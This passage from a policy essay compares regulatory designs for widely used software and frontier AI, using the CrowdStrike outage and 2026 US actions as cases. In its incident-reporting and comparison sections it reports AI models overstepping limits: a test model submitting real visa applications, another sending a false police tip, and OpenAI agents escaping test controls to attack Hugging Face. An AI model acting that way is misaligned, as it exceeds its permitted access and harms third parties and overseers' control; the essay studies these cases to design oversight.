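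The Cyber Resilience Act avoids the delay for products already on its lists. But if an unlisted type of product suddenly becomes important, the Commission has to amend the list and normally give makers at least a year to prepare for a stricter assessment. For a fast-growing product, it would be quicker to require the maker to report its number of installations every quarter, with new duties starting automatically once that number passes a threshold. If hospitals, airlines and other essential services kept registers like DORA's, regulators could use them alongside DORA's to check the reported numbers.

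Measures of exposure should account for the likely loss per installation as well as the number of installations. Suppose a game runs on 50 million phones and a failure costs each user $5, for a total loss of $250 million. A program on 200,000 hospital computers would cause a loss of $1 billion if a failure cost $5,000 per computer. A rule based only on installations would place much heavier duties on the game.

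### Staying just below the line

A single threshold can give a software maker a strong incentive to stop growing just below it. Suppose a maker earns $20 a year from each user and must spend $23 million on extra testing once it has a million users. Just below the threshold, it earns nearly $20 million. Above the threshold, it would need 2.15 million users to have $20 million left after paying for the tests. The maker might turn away customers or split its product in two to stay below the threshold.

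Firms do keep themselves just below regulatory thresholds. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many companies just under that size. An AI developer could similarly stop training a model just short of 10^25 operations, and a trading venue could exceed its threshold in only three months out of every six. Where the threshold depends on product type, the firm with the security tool could present it as mainly a malware remover to stay in class I.

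Regulators can reduce these incentives by counting related products together and by keeping the power to designate firms that fall below the threshold, as the EU AI Act does. They can also introduce duties one at a time, so that no single step costs much.

### A separate line for each duty

Different precautions become worthwhile at different levels of exposure. Let N be the number of machines, h the loss on each if they all fail, and p the yearly chance that this happens. A duty that costs c a year and prevents a fraction r of the expected harm is worth requiring if

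N > c / (p × r × h).

Dividing Parametrix's $5.4 billion loss estimate by 8.5 million machines gives about $600 per machine. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate covers Fortune 500 companies and the machines include many outside that group. The table uses $600 and a 1 per cent yearly chance of failure, with invented figures for the cost and effect of each duty.

| Duty | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Worthwhile by itself above | Worthwhile if the maker already does everything in the rows above |
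|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | $500,000 | 90% | 93,000 machines | 93,000 machines |
| Tested recovery plan | $1 million | 50% | 330,000 machines | 3.3 million machines |
| Independent testing | $5 million | 50% | 1.7 million machines | 33 million machines |

On these figures, the firm with 8.5 million machines should release updates in stages and have a tested recovery plan, but independent testing would cost more than it saved. If a failure cost $6,000 per machine, which is plausible in a hospital, every threshold would be a tenth as high and the firm should do all three. The cost of a failure per machine therefore matters as much as the number of machines. An agency that knew neither precisely could still require staged releases with confidence, because a product like this is far above the threshold for them at either cost.

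A regulator could also base some duties on how many machines a maker can change within an hour. Firms could avoid those duties by releasing updates more slowly, which would usually make the updates safer. With a limit of one million machines an hour, the security tool's maker would need about eight hours to reach all its customers. That would be acceptable for most updates but dangerous during a fast-moving attack, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies. The limit would not prevent harm from a fault that takes effect only on a certain date, or from an attacker who takes over the update system and ignores the limit. Requirements for recovery plans and protection of update servers should therefore depend on the total number of machines, however slowly the maker normally releases updates.

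## Agency designs that have been proposed

A public body would have to set these thresholds and check that makers had met their duties. Scholars and legislators have proposed five main designs: an agency that approves products, one that offers optional certificates, a licensing or testing office for frontier AI, a board that investigates failures, and software examiners inside existing regulators. In 2026 the US government restricted access to some new AI models without creating an agency or passing a law.

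### An approval agency

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposes a similar federal agency for software. The agency could set standards, including standards for dividing liability among the firms that write, sell and use a program. It could make companies disclose how their programs work, either to the public or to a few outside experts. It could also keep the most dangerous programs off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective for their intended use.

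In one of Tutt's examples, the maker of a self-driving car must show with 95 per cent confidence that the car is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, that would take about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. The agency could also approve a program for limited use, such as cruise control on highways, and penalise a company that sold it for anything else.

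Tutt's proposed agency would choose which programs to examine by how hard they are to predict and explain. His scale runs from a "white box", which follows fixed instructions, to a program that can improve itself. The agency would not examine most programs with predictable outputs. But a simple program can do enormous damage if millions of machines run it. CrowdStrike's code was following fixed instructions when it read a 21st value from a list of 20, so Tutt's agency would probably not have examined it.

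Tutt modeled the agency's structure on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director whom the president could not easily dismiss. The bureau writes rules, brings cases and gets its funding from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress's yearly budget. Tutt warned that a court had already found the director's protection from dismissal unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2020. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head told staff to stop nearly all their work. An agency with this structure would be less independent than Tutt hoped.

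Tutt expects courts to adapt too slowly, partly because nobody has a settled idea of what it means for an algorithm to be negligent. He also wants Congress to act before a disaster. Congress required safety reviews for medicines only in 1938, after a company had dissolved a drug in a poisonous liquid without testing it the year before, killing more than 100 people, including many children. Those reviews later allowed the FDA to delay thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide but only a handful in the United States.

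The power to keep a product off the market may influence rich companies more than fines do. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that large technology firms often treat fines as an ordinary expense. It also credits the FDA with adding to knowledge about drugs, since companies had little reason to study how their drugs worked until an agency demanded evidence. AI Now adds that regulators should judge benefits and risks together. For a security tool, that would mean comparing the attacks it stops with the crashes it might cause.

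### Where AI differs from medicines

Approval works well for medicines because companies can test a fixed product on a limited number of people. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI.

One problem is deciding what the product is. A pill contains the same compound wherever a patient takes it, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval. Regulators also lack a list of possible harms with reliable probabilities, so they may not know what to test for. A model can also harm people who have never used it, for example by writing a computer worm, whereas a drug's side effects usually stay with the patient.

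The FDA has a partial solution for products that change. Since 2022 it has been able to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself, so the maker does not have to reapply for changes that follow the plan. A software agency could approve CrowdStrike's release process in the same way. This would not solve the problem of unknown harms, because the plan covers only foreseen changes.

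Critics worry most about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large companies would survive the wait more easily than start-ups or universities. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits a year. A month's delay would cost about $830 million, so a month-long review would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,200. In Weil's clinical trial example that chance was 1 in 500, so the review would have to remove about 40 per cent of it. That is a reasonable target if the agency has a good test for the danger, but a month of uninformative tests would cost the same $830 million without reducing the risk.

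The burden on small firms is easier to reduce. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review most new drugs but can waive the fee for a small company's first application. An AI agency could do the same, and could exempt models with modest abilities.

### Optional certificates

Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) describes an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban any. One part of the agency would define AI and write rules for testing in secure environments. The other would employ specialists to examine the test results and decide which systems to certify. Anyone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The developers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, and the victim could collect full damages from any of them.

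Voluntary certification would preserve competition and free choice, but it would work least well for firms that could not pay for the harm they caused. If a certificate required the ideal $46.1 million a year of testing, the hypothetical software company would not apply, even if certified companies never had to pay damages. Without a certificate, it expects testing and damages to cost $23.9 million, because it has only $4 billion to lose.

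The agency could attract the $4 billion company by asking for less testing. The company would accept just under $23.9 million of testing, which would reduce its yearly chance of failure from 0.25 to 0.09 per cent. The total cost to society would fall from $264 million to about $116 million, a large improvement, but the agency would have to set its standard at about half the right level.

Firms would have more reason to get certified under Scherer's plan if customers refused to buy uncertified products, or if the state required uncertified firms to insure against the harm they might cause. The agency would have to judge safety well, since a mistaken certificate would make it harder for victims to sue. Its public examiners would not depend on the companies for business, unlike the private verifiers that California chose in 2026.

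### Licences for frontier AI

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed two versions of a federal office for advanced AI. Their 2023 framework would create an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit the companies, and its staff would have to avoid conflicts of interest. Victims could still sue, and AI companies could not claim the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post.

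Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is narrower. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already have powerful computers and experience with secret work. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over code, training data and other information on request, and could not release those models without taking part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. That minimum is only 5 per cent of what a model earning $20 million a day brings in, so the office would need to impose a larger penalty on a company determined to ignore the rules.

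The bill sets no safety level that a model must reach, so a developer that took part in the tests could release a model that performed badly in them. Supporters can reply that officials need experience with the tests before they can choose a sensible standard. The bill would give the department about a year to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

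A true licence could also face a constitutional challenge. If American courts treated a model or its output as protected speech, the government would probably have to set clear standards for refusing a licence, decide applications quickly and let applicants challenge refusals in court. A published safety standard would help with the legal problem and let developers know what to aim for.

### What the US government did in 2026

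The Trump administration rejected licensing but still gained considerable control over which models companies released. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

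The order rules out a compulsory licence, provides no new money and creates no rights that a company or victim could enforce in court. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days for the review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, Representative Don Beyer objects that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation.

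Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls on what foreigners may buy or use, to stop two models. The government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model (Brennan Center, 2026). This forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way around the model's safeguards, and finds no sign of a formal test or an agreed threshold.

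OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this restriction to pressure from the administration.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Some of the companies consulted on it are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, reaches a similar conclusion and complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

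Whether this counts as licensing depends on which half of Carpenter and Ezell's definition matters more. The government showed that it could keep a model off the market, which is the power that licensing relies on. But it published no minimum set of experiments, so developers could not know what evidence would win approval. This leaves developers with much of the burden of an approval system and gives the public little assurance that the tests are adequate.

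The legal basis is also weak. Just Security points out that the order cites no statute that would support a compulsory permit, and expects courts to block one quickly. Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress wrote it to control exports, not to judge domestic product safety.

The system is also not well protected from politics. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It would be easier for a president to punish or reward a particular developer through such an arrangement than through an agency with published tests and a right of appeal.

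The administration has since relied mostly on promises. At the end of September it created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, and the president signed a non-binding accord with leading developers that endorses outside audits. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) adds that the task force's chairman may let the industry form its own organisation to set standards.

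### A board that investigates failures

An investigation board examines accidents and recommends changes, but it does not decide what companies may sell. The National Transportation Safety Board, which examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots after the 737 MAX crashes, can demand documents and testimony but cannot write rules or fine anyone. It publishes the cause of an accident with recommendations that the Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days. Congress funds its roughly 400 staff, so it does not depend on the companies it investigates. Plaintiffs suing for damages can use facts the board's investigators collected as evidence, but not the board's conclusions.

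The United States tried a weaker version for cybersecurity. In May 2021, after the attack on SolarWinds, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which told the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board. Its members were officials and private experts who served part-time, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provided its staff. The board had no power to demand evidence, and an executive order could not keep its findings out of court.

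The board published three reports. The first, in 2022, was about the flaw in Log4j, and the second was about a group of young hackers called Lapsus$. The third, in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it. A month after the report, Microsoft announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on security.

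This was a notable result for a board that could not fine anyone, although Microsoft had started a security programme before the report and was also under pressure from customers. The rest of the board's record is less impressive. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it never published a review of that attack, and it did not review the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage. A review of the outage would have required the board to deal with a conflict of interest, because one of its members, Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founded CrowdStrike.

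In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. A board created by statute, with full-time staff and the power to demand evidence, would have been harder to stop and less dependent on people from the industry.

One objection is that a board acts only after something has gone wrong, which is a serious weakness if the first failure is a catastrophe. Supporters can reply that a board may also investigate near misses, such as the Linux crashes that CrowdStrike's software reportedly caused in April 2024, but the board would first have to hear about them.

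### Protecting firms that report

Companies have good reasons to keep a near miss secret. Under Weil's proposal, a court could make a developer pay for the catastrophe it had risked, and a detailed report would help the plaintiff prove its case. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report can show what engineers knew and when, which is as useful to a prosecutor as to another developer trying to avoid the same mistake.

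In October 2026, three US agencies, including the NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance on such reports. It covers near misses and cases where an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls by taking significant actions nobody told it to take, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It advises developers to preserve evidence, find the cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

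Hoefer's main example is a test model at Anthropic that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not notice until late September. A duty to report immediately would not have helped during those two months because the company did not know about the tip, so a regulator would also need to require monitoring.

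Federal policy on punishing companies that submit reports has shifted quickly. In October the Super Intelligence Force warned developers that it would not tolerate late reports. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November the Force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. The article relies on an unnamed official's description of a private meeting.

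The accounts differ on who would benefit. Eastland describes an incentive for AI developers to report critical incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from a Washington research centre, describes protection for companies affected by AI-driven attacks if they report in good faith. This difference matters because a hospital that hackers have broken into deserves more leniency than a developer whose own agents did the hacking. In either case, the advice concerns action by regulators, and federal agencies cannot stop victims from suing.

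Lawmakers can protect a report without excusing the conduct it describes. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 prevents plaintiffs from using a company's report to CISA as evidence, but they can still sue over the incident and demand the company's original records. Similarly, under a proposed Defense Department programme, officials would promise not to penalise a contractor that submits a report "on the basis of that report alone", according to Mondaq.

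Pilots who report an accidental violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA, which does not regulate pilots, removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a confidential reporting system for AI incidents, modelled partly on the FAA's. Removing names would work less well for frontier AI, because other developers could often guess which of the few leading companies had sent a report.

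Voluntary reports will tend to come from the more careful companies. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require designated developers to report to the Commerce Secretary. A compulsory system could penalize companies for hiding an incident and protect the reports they file, so that they would be better off reporting an incident than hiding it.

### Examiners inside existing regulators

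Hilary Allen, who wants stricter standards for critical financial software, would build the necessary expertise inside financial regulators. They already send examiners into banks, so some examiners could be software engineers who check how a bank tests its programs and what happens if one fails.

Oversight through bank examination needs less new law than the other designs because the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 already lets federal banking regulators examine outside firms that perform certain services for banks. Several of these regulators fund themselves with fees from the industry. Their examination reports are usually confidential, which encourages banks to be open but means that victims can seldom use the reports in court. Passing an examination does not protect a bank or its supplier from liability.

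Sector examiners understand what depends on the software. A hospital inspector is more likely than a general software regulator to know that a failed screen could hide a dangerous drug interaction. But their powers vary widely. The regulator of American credit unions could examine technology suppliers during preparations for the year 2000, but that power expired at the end of 2001.

Tutt opposes leaving oversight to separate agencies because they might impose different rules on the same program in a car and in a drone, and lessons from one field might not reach the other. Allen's own concern about a shortage of engineers also becomes more serious if every agency has to compete for them.

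A shared team would reduce both problems. If ten agencies each hired 20 engineers at $250,000 a year per engineer, they would spend $50 million a year. If an outage like CrowdStrike's has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $5.4 billion, the expected annual loss is $54 million, so the engineers would have to prevent nearly all of it to justify their cost on that basis alone. A team of 30 serving all ten agencies would cost $7.5 million a year and would have to prevent only about a seventh of the loss. The engineers would also find other faults, so even hiring all 200 might be worthwhile.

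### Where each design would have acted

The July 2024 update and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents are useful tests of these designs, because both happened before most of the designs would have required a check.

| Design | CrowdStrike's faulty update | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approval agency (Tutt) | No review, because the code followed fixed instructions | Review before sale, after the break-in |
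| Optional certificate (Scherer) | Nothing, because the plan covers only AI | Rules for secure testing if OpenAI sought a certificate |
| Licensing body (2023 framework) | Nothing | Possible audit during development |
| Evaluation office (2025 bill) | Nothing | Tests before release, after the break-in |
| Investigation board | Report after the outage, or after an earlier near miss | Report after the break-in, or after an earlier escape |
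| Sector examiners | Questions to banks, airlines and hospitals beforehand | Nothing while the models were in testing |
| US access framework of 2026 | Nothing | Tests of hacking ability, but not of OpenAI's controls |

Sector examiners had the best chance of preventing the CrowdStrike outage. They could have asked banks and hospitals whether one supplier could change all their important computers at once. The answer was yes, because customers could not delay rule files. If examiners had objected, enough large customers might have demanded the option to delay them. CrowdStrike introduced that option within weeks of the outage, so the obstacle was evidently not technical. But examiners would have had to think of the question, and CrowdStrike's own engineers had not treated these files as dangerous.

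An approval agency could also have acted if it had chosen products by their societal exposure instead of their complexity. It could have refused to approve any process that sent a file to millions of machines without first trying it on a few, and it would not have needed to find the missing 21st value to do so.

For frontier AI, when an agency's authority begins matters more than what form the agency takes. Under both the 2025 Senate bill and the 2026 access framework, OpenAI's models would have been checked before release, which is too late if a model escapes during a test. A check under the framework might even have confirmed that the models were good at hacking without covering whether OpenAI could contain them. A licensing body could prevent such escapes by inspecting a developer's controls before the developer runs dangerous tests, and by requiring the developer to report every escape.

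If OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes, as California alleges, an agency that had received reports of them could have ordered the company to stop the tests before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Without the power to stop the tests, the agency could only have warned OpenAI about a problem the company was already overlooking.
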